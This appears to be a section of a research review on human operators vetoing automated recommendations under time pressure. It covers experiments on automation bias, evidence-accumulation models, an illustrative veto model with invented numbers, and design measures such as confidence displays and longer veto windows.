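*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examined cases in which the pathologist had already made a mistake on her own. If the AI's estimate was wrong in the same direction and within 15 percentage points of hers, she gave it more weight than her own first estimate (0.60 compared with 0.25). If it was further away, she gave the two about equal weight (0.43 and 0.47). The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The weights for the close cases are uncertain, because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers a person relied on.

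They expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it seemed to weaken it. According to their model, the gap between the final estimate and the AI's was about 65% of the original gap without the countdown and 56% with it. This is largely another way of describing the increase in alignment, since people who move closer to the AI whatever it recommends will depend less on whether it agrees with them.

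The result matters for vetoes because it involves errors that people cannot catch using their own judgement. An operator who mistakes an airliner for a missile has no reason to object when the computer makes the same mistake.

### A clock that nobody had to obey

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured something closer to how often people accept wrong advice. They asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. Two medicines worked for each alien, but the best one treated more symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the other effective one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

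Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien. The numbers turned orange, then red, and then went below zero, but people could keep working. Sessions were equally long with and without the countdown, so the clock added pressure to hurry without reducing people's total time.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Those who saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle followed 51% of its faulty recommendations without the clock and 56% with it, which was not a significant increase (p = .13). But people who had worked with the clock kept working fast after it disappeared, much as Rice's students continued to comply with their aid once they had more time. This made the conditions more alike and could have hidden an effect of the clock.

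The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the clock or without it. This time, people who saw the advice along with the puzzle followed significantly more faulty recommendations with the clock than without it (p = .008). They were also faster than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, and about as accurate. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that immediate advice gave the best balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure.

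This is the clearest evidence here that time pressure can make people accept more faulty advice from an AI, but the recommendations counted as faulty included adequate medicines. Someone who accepted every adequate medicine and rejected every wrong one would have followed about 50% of the faulty recommendations, close to the 51% in the first experiment. The increase in the second experiment could therefore have come partly from people settling for an adequate medicine, which would have been reasonable because the researchers had asked them to treat as many patients as possible.

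An operator with a veto who accepts a second-best route because she is busy may be using her time well, but one who lets a missile launch at an airliner is not. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to report separately how often operators accept adequate recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Judging hotel reviews for a bonus

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The task is very hard, and people in earlier research were right only about 55% of the time. The experimenters chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half of them.

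Each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents, but under time pressure participants earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds. One group saw the AI's verdict alone, another also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and a third read a short explanation by ChatGPT. The experimenters had asked ChatGPT to justify the verdict whether it was right or wrong.

In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, time pressure made participants who had been wrong significantly less likely to switch to the AI's correct verdict (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). It also made those who had been right significantly less likely to keep their answer when the AI was wrong (p = .009). Haduong and Smith report no significant effects of this kind in the other two groups.

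They suggest that hurried participants relied more on the AI, and one participant reported simply going along with it under time pressure. Greater reliance would explain why people gave up more correct answers, but it should also have made them accept more of the AI's corrections, and they accepted fewer. A better explanation may be that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad, perhaps because ChatGPT could make either verdict sound convincing. This change might not show up in an agreement rate, because accepting more wrong advice and less right advice could leave the rate unchanged.

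Time pressure seemed to reduce final accuracy slightly, from about 55% to 52%. The size of the drop is uncertain because Haduong and Smith list identical accuracies for all three groups in a table but report elsewhere that the groups differed significantly. The AI was right only half of the time, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people would treat a reliable one. It also does not show how hurried people treat a language model's own judgement, because ChatGPT wrote only the explanations and a much simpler program produced the verdicts.

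Participants under time pressure took an average of 20 seconds per review, although they had 30. In Swaroop's first experiment, people who saw the clock and got the advice along with the puzzle took an average of 39 seconds, well under the recommended 60. In both studies, people typically hurried more than the clock required, and operators with a veto might do the same.

In another condition, the stakes were high: participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed, probably because extra thought helps little when people cannot tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones.

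### When the pressure begins

A deadline's effect may depend on which part of the decision it shortens. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied people who answered first and then saw an AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, time pressure made these people rely on the AI more in some cases and less in others, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

This could happen because people who have to rush their first judgement may feel unsure of it and defer to the AI. If the pressure begins only after the advice appears, they may keep their first answer because they have no time to consider the advice. Neither case exactly matches a veto, where the operator usually sees the recommendation before making a judgement.

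Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied people who used an AI's suggestions to predict how well students would perform. Rosbach and colleagues report that people with less time found it harder to move away from the AI's suggestion. Their position is closer to the operator's, since she too starts from the computer's answer and has to find a reason to reject it.

### Military decisions with AI advice

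The Belgian cadets and officers in the simulated drone study also received advice from an AI, after reading each scenario but before deciding whether to attack. Salatino and colleagues found no effect of the deadline on how often participants attacked, which is less surprising given that two-thirds of the scenarios had an obvious answer. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios with enemies and no risk to civilians, and in 2% of those in which an attack was clearly wrong. Neither the AI nor the deadline could have changed these figures much.

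The remaining scenarios were moral dilemmas, in which an attack could harm civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 60% of these. Advice had more room to influence decisions in these dilemmas, but they had no agreed right answer by which to judge whether following it was a mistake.

The AI affected participants' sense of responsibility more than the deadline did. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it, compared with 71 under the four-second deadline and 73 under the 15-second one. If a participant did not answer in time, the AI's recommendation did not take effect and the next scenario began. In a veto system, the attack would have gone ahead, and an operator who had run out of time might have felt even less responsible for it.

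### Which experiments found which effect?

The table separates three possible effects of time pressure: more agreement with the AI, more acceptance of its wrong advice, and worse final decisions.

| Experiment | More agreement? | More wrong advice accepted? | Worse final decisions? | What happened when time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology | Yes, alignment rose from 0.49 to 0.55 | No increase in harmful reversals (19 of 280 in both conditions) | No significant change with the AI | The image blurred, but people could still answer |
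| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | Not reported | No significant increase (51% to 56% with immediate advice) | Little change with immediate advice | The clock went below zero, but people could still answer |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Not reported | Yes, with immediate advice, but this includes adequate medicines | Accuracy under the clock was similar for all kinds of AI help | The clock went below zero, but people could still answer |
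| Haduong and Smith, hotel reviews | Not reported | Yes, with ChatGPT's explanations | Slightly | People could still answer, but lost the bonus |
| Salatino and colleagues, drone attacks | Not reported | Not reported | No significant change in the share of attacks, which is not a measure of quality | The next scenario began |

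## Why might less time mean less checking?

An operator who lets a wrong recommendation through may have started to check it and run out of time, or may have chosen not to check it. Experiments give some support to both explanations, and they also show that people can look at information that contradicts the computer without taking it in. The most detailed studies of these failures did not vary the deadline, so applying their results to short veto windows is partly guesswork.

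### Working faster, ignoring information or skipping the check

People short of time can do the same work faster, use less of the information, or leave part of the job undone. Psychologists call these responses acceleration, filtering and omission. Suppose an air-defence operator normally compares an aircraft's speed, height and flight plan with the computer's label. With only ten seconds, she could read all three more quickly, look only at the height, or accept the label without checking it. The last response is omission in this sense, but it isn't an omission error, because the label is on her screen and she has decided not to check it.

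*Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews a task in which participants watched five shipping lanes from a drone, with cloud hiding part of the view, and classified ships by the equipment on their decks. The researchers used participants' answers and response times to estimate how fast they took in information. Under tighter deadlines, participants took in information faster but became worse at separating the right answer from the wrong one, so their accuracy fell. When they also had to respond to an unrelated signal, they shifted attention from it to the ships. The extra effort made up for only part of the lost time. These participants classified the ships themselves rather than checking a computer's answers, but an operator who rushes a check could plausibly have the same problem.

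The hurried luggage screeners may have been filtering when they did best in the quarter of the image where most weapons were. As for omission, Boag and colleagues describe simulated air traffic control in which having to remember an extra task slowed people down. Under tighter deadlines, they were significantly more likely to miss the time limit for reporting a possible collision. But time pressure does not always change how people work. The StrikeView participants used much the same sequences of actions in both scenarios.

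### Attention moves away from an aid that is usually right

People also neglect checks when nobody is hurrying them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) attributes this mainly to people withdrawing attention from the information they would need to check an automated aid. On this account, most automation bias has the same cause as complacency, the failure to monitor an automated process closely enough.

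In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe how operators might come to check an aid less. Each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong as a result, she checks even less. A failure reverses the process, and the researchers expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

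One experiment used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and carried out the repair if the operator agreed. Operators could check the diagnosis by clicking on hidden readings, which stayed visible for ten seconds each. The software recorded which readings they opened.

In an experiment with 88 engineering students, a diagnostic aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. In the longer sessions, these students opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. When the aid made a mistake at the end, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 without one.

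The results gave less support to the other half of the account, that people check a system less after it has repeatedly been right. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses accepted the final error about as often as those who had seen five (5 of 44 compared with 6 of 44). A two-hour session may be too short for such a habit to form, since operators normally work with a system for months or years.

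The students had no deadline for their answers. But the attentional account suggests that a short window could make neglect worse, because an operator with little time has more to gain by moving her attention to other work. This prediction still needs testing.

### Looking at the contradiction and missing it

Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her flight simulator came from not looking, but that explains only about half of those in the life-support simulation. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues with 56 students, 18 accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one reading they needed, but the other 11 had opened every one. In the experiment with 88 students, 11 accepted the final error, of whom six had skipped a reading they needed and five had not. Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had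 opened everything they needed to reject it.

In the earlier experiment, when the readings did not fit the aid's diagnosis, students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading. Those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than usual. In the later experiment, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had decided and asked what the readings had been. Four of the five students who had opened all the readings but still accepted the diagnosis could not recall them correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been well below normal. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had gaps in their recall.

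Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the students carried out the check without paying attention to the result. The recall evidence comes from four people, who might have misremembered a reading to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The viewing times are harder to explain that way, because the software recorded them before the students decided.

An operator who opens a flight plan may therefore not have verified anything. Time pressure could plausibly make verification less likely by shortening each look, but these experiments cannot show whether it does.

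### When a quick answer saves no time

The arrangement itself can give people a reason to skip checks. In the earlier experiment, one version of the aid carried out the repair once the student agreed, while the other versions left the repair to the student. Students with the first version accepted diagnoses faster and did less of the most laborious checking, which for complex faults meant adjusting the system and watching what happened. Each check delayed the repair, because the aid started it only after they agreed.

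Manzey and colleagues contrast this with a 2002 study by Lorenz and others, who used essentially the same task but gave some participants a veto. The aid sent the repair order at the end of a fixed interval unless the operator stopped it. These operators spent more time cross-checking the diagnosis than people whose aid only recommended actions, although one might fear that a veto would make them complacent. One explanation is that an operator with a veto could not speed up the repair by agreeing early, so using the interval to check caused no delay.

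The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Manzey and colleagues point out that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice had strong effects. Lorenz's team also compared the veto with manual repair rather than with approval. Even if a fixed interval encourages checking, it can do so only when it is long enough for a check and the operator has nothing more urgent to do.

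### A race between two answers

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with evidence-accumulation models. Suppose an air traffic controller has to decide whether two aircraft will pass dangerously close to each other. In one version, the linear ballistic accumulator, each possible answer, "conflict" and "no conflict", has its own running total of evidence. Each total starts at a random level and rises at a steady rate as she watches the aircraft. The rate is usually higher for the correct answer. She gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first, and her response time is the time that total takes to get there plus the time she needs to take in the display and press a key.

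In an invented example, the aircraft are in conflict, and the controller gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold of 60 points. The total for "conflict" starts at 0 and rises by 10 points a second, so it needs 6 seconds. The total for "no conflict" happens to start at 20 and rises by 6 points a second, so it needs 6.7 seconds. The controller correctly answers "conflict". If she is in a hurry, she may settle for less evidence and lower both thresholds to 40. "Conflict" then needs 4 seconds but "no conflict" needs only 3.3, so she gives the wrong answer. She answers almost three seconds sooner, but the evidence has too little time to overcome the accidental lead of "no conflict".

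A controller with a lower threshold still checks the aircraft, but she stops sooner, before time runs out. Time can also end a decision directly. *The timed racing diffusion model of decision making*, by Hawkins and Heathcote, adds a timer to the race, which can trigger an answer once a person has spent long enough on the decision. Under a veto, an external deadline ends the race, and the recommendation takes effect even if more evidence has built up against it than for it.

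### How advice changes the race

In this race, a computer's advice could speed up the total for the answer it recommends, slow down the total for the other answer, or change how much evidence the person requires. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) fitted a model to find out which of these happened. Twenty-four people each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft, half without help and half with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

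Working alone, participants were right 89% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 94% when the aid was right and fell to 73% when it was wrong. They followed 27% of the wrong advice but also made mistakes on 11% of comparable pairs without advice, so the wrong advice raised their error rate by about 16 percentage points.

In the model, this happened mostly because the aid slowed the answer it had not recommended. The aid sped up the recommended answer only slightly and hardly changed the thresholds. In the invented example, suppose wrong advice slows the total for "conflict" from 10 points a second to 8. If neither answer has a head start and the threshold is 60, the controller still gets it right, but she needs 7.5 seconds instead of 6. If "no conflict" starts 20 points ahead, it now wins. Wrong advice therefore causes some errors and delays some correct answers, and the experiment found both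 effects.

Slowing the opposing answer cannot produce a decision alone, because the recommended answer still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach its threshold. Strickland and colleagues suggest that participants used the advice this way to avoid relying on it completely. Participants also had good reason to be careful, because accepting wrong advice reduced their bonus much more than rejecting right advice did.

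People seem to let a more reliable aid influence their decisions more directly. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in a similar task. Participants treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser. According to the model, they counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for the recommended answer. Participants who did this more also tended to trust the aid more. Such advice could in principle provide enough evidence to reach the threshold for an answer, with little or no information from the aircraft. The researchers interpret their result as consistent with giving the aid more autonomous influence, but it does not show that people answered without looking.

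Neither study provides evidence about shorter deadlines. In the 2021 study, every decision had the same eight-second limit. People typically answered in about two seconds and missed the limit on fewer than 0.2% of trials. The 2023 study varied the aid's reliability, and its summary includes no comparison of deadlines.

In these models, if advice gave the recommended answer a head start, a deadline that lowered the threshold would make the advice more influential, because a 20-point start is a third of the way to a threshold of 60 but half of the way to 40. Strickland and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found no support for it. If advice instead changes how fast the totals rise, a lower threshold should mainly add random mistakes, without giving the advice more weight relative to what the person sees. A deadline could still give the advice more weight by making people worse at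 reading the display.

People in the 2021 experiment took an average of 2.48 seconds to correctly reject wrong advice, compared with 2.02 seconds to answer similar pairs correctly without advice. This delay matters more for a veto, because silence counts as acceptance and only a rejection has to meet the deadline.

These models treat a decision as one steady build-up of evidence, so they may not suit longer checks. Boag and colleagues found that the models fit decisions averaging about two to ten seconds well, but warn that slower decisions may involve several separate stages. A check that involves opening a flight plan, reading it and then calling the aircraft has such stages.

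### A simple model of a veto

A rougher model can separate unfinished checks from checks that never began:

v(W) = s × F(W − r) × d

Here v is the chance that the operator vetoes a wrong recommendation, and W is the decision window in seconds. She needs r seconds to notice the recommendation and press the button, which leaves W − r seconds for the check. She starts a check with probability s, and F(W − r) is the probability that a check she starts is finished in that time. A finished check reveals the error with probability d.

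The values in this example are invented. Let r be 3 seconds, s be 0.9 and d be 0.8. Half of all checks take less than 12 seconds, but some take much longer (the times are lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.5). The chance of a veto is then about 0.10 with a 10-second window, 0.55 with 20 seconds, 0.68 with 30 and 0.72 with 60. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 wrong recommendations.

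| Decision window | No check started | Check unfinished | Check finished, error missed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 774 | 25 | 101 |
| 20 seconds | 100 | 219 | 136 | 545 |
| 30 seconds | 100 | 47 | 171 | 682 |
| 60 seconds | 100 | 1 | 180 | 719 |

Lengthening the window from 10 to 20 seconds stops 444 more of the 1,000 errors, because many checks need only a little more time. Lengthening it from 30 to 60 seconds stops only 37 more, because nearly every check finishes within 30 seconds. The veto rate cannot rise above s × d, or 0.72, however long the window is. The remaining errors get through because the operator either did not check or checked and saw nothing wrong.

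The model leaves out vetoes of correct recommendations and vetoes made on a hunch before a check is finished. It also treats s and d as fixed. An operator who accelerates or filters would finish more checks in time but probably find fewer errors, so d would fall as F rose. Anyone using the model to set a real window would have to measure all of these quantities first.

The chance of starting a check, s, could also depend on the length of the window. In the example, only 14% of checks finish within ten seconds. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the operator would have to start about 180 checks for each error she stopped, compared with about 26 in a 30-second window. An operator who had learned this from experience might sensibly stop checking in short windows and use the time for other work. If s fell from 0.9 to 0.3 at ten seconds, the chance of a veto would drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

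This would be strategic neglect, and researchers could not identify it from the veto rate alone. One operator might start a check on only 45% of recommendations and take a median of 12 seconds, while another starts one on 90% but takes a median of 20 seconds. With a 20-second window, both would veto about 27% of wrong recommendations. With 60 seconds, the slower operator would veto 71%, but the other would veto only 36% unless she also started checking more often when given more time.

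## Which measures help people catch errors when time is short?

Researchers have found several ways to make people check a computer's advice more carefully, but most of them take time, and few experiments have tried them with a short deadline. In the most direct test, people got more information about the computer's reasoning. They became more accurate but still did worse when they had less time. Related experiments suggest that such information mainly helps people accept correct advice and does little to help them catch errors.

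Some measures lead operators to start checks they would otherwise skip, while others help them finish checks sooner. Suppose the operator in the simple veto model, which uses invented numbers, starts a check on half of the computer's recommendations instead of 90%, with everything else unchanged. The table shows how many of 1,000 wrong recommendations she would veto.

| What changes | 10-second window | 30-second window |
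|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 379 |
| She starts a check 90% of the time | 101 | 682 |
| Her checks take half as long | 248 | 399 |

Persuading an operator to check more often stops 303 more errors when she has thirty seconds, but only 45 more when she has ten, because she can't finish most of the extra checks. Faster checks stop 192 more errors with ten seconds and 20 more with thirty. A measure that works well in an experiment without a deadline may therefore be the wrong choice for a ten-second veto.

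### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a computer's advice. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds, and the display showed either less or more of the computer's reasoning. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. Showing more of the reasoning improved accuracy and trust in the computer but did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

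The information may still have helped people in a hurry. For example, it might raise accuracy from 75% to 80% when people have 25 seconds, and from 70% to 75% when they have 12. The shorter deadline would lower accuracy by five percentage points with either display, but people with 12 seconds and the better display would do as well as people with 25 seconds and the worse one.

The larger problem for a veto is that, in the experiment with two deadlines, the information helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the computer (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency Improves the Accuracy of Automation Use*). Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined six experiments with this kind of task. They found that, on average, people with more information accepted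 more right advice and made correct decisions faster, but did not reject significantly more wrong advice.

Under a veto, that would mean fewer needless interruptions but about as many errors getting through, even though overall accuracy had improved.

The design of the display may explain this. In the 2025 version of the task, participants chose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Rain and other conditions marked on a map could change these figures. The fuller display added bar graphs showing how the computer had calculated each figure. When the computer left out a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the graph, so participants could catch the error by comparing the graph with the map. Someone who read only the graph would have had no independent check on the recommendation, because both came from the same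 faulty calculation.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that more information did not improve accuracy and that people with it verified the computer's advice less. Expectations seem to matter too. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff and others, described by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, participants knew how reliable the aid was before each block of missions. More information helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Most operators with a veto would presumably expect their system to be highly reliable, since few organisations would let an unreliable one act by default.

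Of the deadline experiments on these measures, the one with a twelve-second limit is the most relevant, because its limit is close to the ten-second veto that writers attribute to the Patriot. But participants had to accept or reject each recommendation, so the experiment did not test what happens when silence counts as acceptance.

### Describing the problem without recommending a response

A display can describe a problem and leave the response to the operator, or it can tell her what to do. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, call these status displays and command displays. Their project was developing a system to warn pilots about ice, which can form on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft. The ice's location matters because a pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall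 but raises it to recover from a tailplane stall.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested a status display and a command display with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, particularly with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots mostly went wrong by following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira and others on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a single best decision.

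Sarter and Schroeder's preference for status displays is plausible, because a pilot who has to choose the response herself has a reason to consider what else she knows. But her other evidence may be poor. In a survey by the icing project, 93% of the regional airline pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, and pilots cannot always see the tailplane. Only 386 of the 6,407 questionnaires came back, so the exact share may not hold for pilots in general.

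More recent evidence favours recommendations. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that people assigning unmanned vehicles were faster and more accurate when the computer recommended a decision. They seemed to examine the extra information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. The two results are compatible because an aid that is usually right can improve overall accuracy and still make its occasional errors harder to catch. Designers have to decide whether overall accuracy or catching those errors matters more.

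Sarter and Schroeder also varied when the icing began, which may have changed how long pilots had to respond, but their summary doesn't include a result for this. A status display could slow the operator down, because she has to work out the response as well as understand the problem.

An operator with a veto has to see the action the computer has selected, because otherwise she can't tell what she is vetoing. A designer can still show the evidence beside the action, for example that an aircraft labelled hostile is climbing slowly along an airline route. If the evidence comes from a separate source and takes a second to read, it could let her check the action within ten seconds.

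Bragg and colleagues also describe a way to save time before the check begins. A simulator study with 24 pilots tested vibrating signals that indicated the onset, location and severity of icing. The signals were meant to inform pilots without giving them even more to look at, and the researchers considered the results promising. A vibration could help an operator who is busy with a chat message notice that a veto window has opened, although the study was about noticing ice, not catching a computer's mistakes.

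### Showing when the aid is unsure

Knowing which recommendations are most likely to be wrong would help operators who can check only a few. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment.

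The pilots who saw the aid's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it didn't work. This is one of the most encouraging results for any measure, and it comes from experienced pilots. But some of the benefit may have depended on getting a second chance. A pilot who follows bad advice can feel the aircraft respond badly and try something else, whereas an operator who lets an interceptor launch may be unable to call it back.

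Some pilots also used the confidence display crudely. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that a common strategy was to reject every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones. An air-defence operator who did this would prevent some attacks on friendly aircraft but would also stop the system from intercepting some real missiles.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested a simpler version with 131 students, who each judged 200 missions. The aid was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation also came with a label saying whether the aid's confidence was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time or workload.

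When the aid was labelled only somewhat confident, the students rejected more of its wrong advice than when it was labelled highly confident, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and rated their workload higher. The labels changed how often they agreed with the aid but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In two earlier studies by Bartlett and McCarley, people judging whether an image contained more blue or orange dots likewise did no better when the aid expressed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds.

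The icing pilots may have benefited more because their display changed during the approach, or because they had other cues to turn to when confidence fell. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

A confidence label is one of the more promising measures for a ten-second window because an operator can read it almost instantly. However, the students took longer over doubtful advice, which is a concern because under a veto the operator most needs to answer those recommendations before the window closes. Every student had up to 25 seconds, and neither that experiment nor McGuirl and Sarter's compared deadlines.

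### Letting operators see the aid fail

Training can deliberately include automation failures, so that operators don't see their first one in a real emergency. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid for the simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training skipped fewer of the checks needed to confirm its diagnoses.

Manzey and colleagues report that five of 24 participants (21%) accepted a wrong diagnosis. In a related experiment by the same group, 75% did. People who accepted the error had generally not checked the diagnosis properly. In the later experiment with 88 students, those who had experienced an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis less often.

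These are good results for people who have time to check. Confirming a diagnosis in the simulation required opening two to four readings, and the most complex faults took more work. If an operator spent three seconds on each reading and three more noticing the diagnosis and responding, two readings would take nine seconds and four would take 15, so a ten-second window would be long enough only for the simplest faults.

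Training could make a veto less effective when the window is short. An operator trained to open all four readings might still be on the third when the computer acts, while a less careful operator who looked at one revealing reading might have objected in time. Training for a short window should therefore probably teach operators which single check is most likely to expose an error, and let them practise it at full speed. The life-support experiments did not compare deadlines, so they cannot show whether this would work.

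### Making people answer for their decisions

Another approach is to give people a stronger reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, told students they would be held accountable for their performance with an automated aid. Those held accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors.

In an experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998, *Automation Bias*) found that telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful pilots to begin with, in which case making others feel accountable would not necessarily have the same effect.

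Money can also give people a reason to check automated advice. Tatasciore and colleagues recount an earlier experiment on unmanned vehicles in which mistakes on high-risk missions cost participants more of their bonus. Participants verified the advice more on those missions and rejected more of the wrong advice. But when Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of bonus in 2025, participants were no more likely to ask for extra information on high-risk missions. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, people who could lose money spent longer on their first judgements without becoming noticeably more accurate.

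None of these results shows what accountability does when a check takes longer than the window. Accountability might encourage an operator to drop a less important task and use all ten seconds, which would help if she had been ignoring the recommendation. If she was already checking as fast as she could, it would only add to the pressure.

A measure's effect would also depend on what the operator had to answer for. If her superiors questioned every veto but never the actions she let pass, not vetoing would be safer for her career. If she were accountable for both, she would have less reason to avoid vetoes.

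### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Some interfaces deliberately slow people down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 participants. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice, one made them wait for the advice, and one showed it only if they asked. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most.

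The experiment did not compare deadlines. Among experiments that did, answering before seeing the aid's advice took longer without clearly improving accuracy in Swaroop's medicine puzzles. In the luggage task, it seemed to protect people with an aid from the effects of the shorter time limit.

Letting people ask for help is a milder measure than making them answer first. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) let people choose on each mission whether to see a fuller account of the computer's reasoning, expecting that those who asked for it would study it more carefully. Across two experiments, participants asked for it on only 41% of missions, even though it appeared without delay, and they asked more often when a mission seemed difficult. They were no more accurate than when the display was fixed. People may be poor judges of when they need help, and an aid can be wrong on missions that look easy.

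A ten-second veto window leaves little time for an operator to make her own choice before the computer shows its choice. If she needs six seconds to judge an aircraft, she has four left, and noticing the computer's choice and pressing the button take three of those. If she hasn't answered when the ten seconds end, the computer acts on a choice she has never seen. Showing her the choice partway through would avoid this but leave her even less time to check it.

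Recording a first judgement is more practical when the information arrives well before the recommendation. An air-defence operator who has watched a track for a minute could record that she thinks it is an airliner while it is still out of range. If the computer later labelled it hostile, the display could alert her to the disagreement, and she would only have to decide whether anything had changed. In heavy traffic she could record judgements for only some of the aircraft, so the display could not alert her to disagreements about the rest.

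## How long should a veto window be, and what should happen when it ends?

A veto window should be long enough for the operator to finish nearly every check she starts, including the slow ones. If the action can't wait that long, many errors will go through, and the designer has to decide whether the system should act or stand down when nobody answers. Ruff's second 2004 experiment gives some direct support for a longer window. Support for other choices, such as pausing the system or limiting how many requests arrive at once, is mostly inferred from studies that had no timed veto.

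### Timing the checks

The window has to be long enough for the operator to notice the recommendation, check it and press the button. To find out how long this takes, a designer can give trained operators realistic cases and more time than they need. With a ten-second limit, the designer would record only the checks that finished within ten seconds, and would wrongly conclude that checks are quick. The operators should also have their usual other work to do, because it can delay a check. In Cummings's missile study, many of the Navy participants answered their chat messages before turning to an urgent target.

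The average time an operator needs is a poor guide to how long a veto window should be. In the illustrative veto model, half of all checks take less than 12 seconds, but some take much longer, so the average is 13.6 seconds. Noticing the recommendation and pressing the button add another three seconds. A 16.6-second window would fit the average check, but 40% of checks would be unfinished when it closed. The window would have to be about 30 seconds for 95% of checks to finish, and about 41 seconds for 99%.

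Even a window long enough for 95% of checks could be too short if the slow checks are the ones where the computer is wrong. Suppose checks of wrong recommendations typically take twice as long as the rest. A 30-second window would then be long enough for only 59% of them. The concern is realistic because participants in Strickland's air traffic experiment took longer to reject wrong advice than to judge similar pairs of aircraft without advice. The designer should therefore time checks of wrong recommendations separately and base the window on those times.

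### Testing the window with deliberate errors

The designer also needs to mix wrong recommendations with right ones in a simulator and count how many of the wrong ones go ahead. Checking times do not show whether a veto works, because an operator may skip the check or look at the evidence and see nothing wrong. The wrong recommendations should resemble the mistakes the real system is likely to make, including ones that would also mislead a person.

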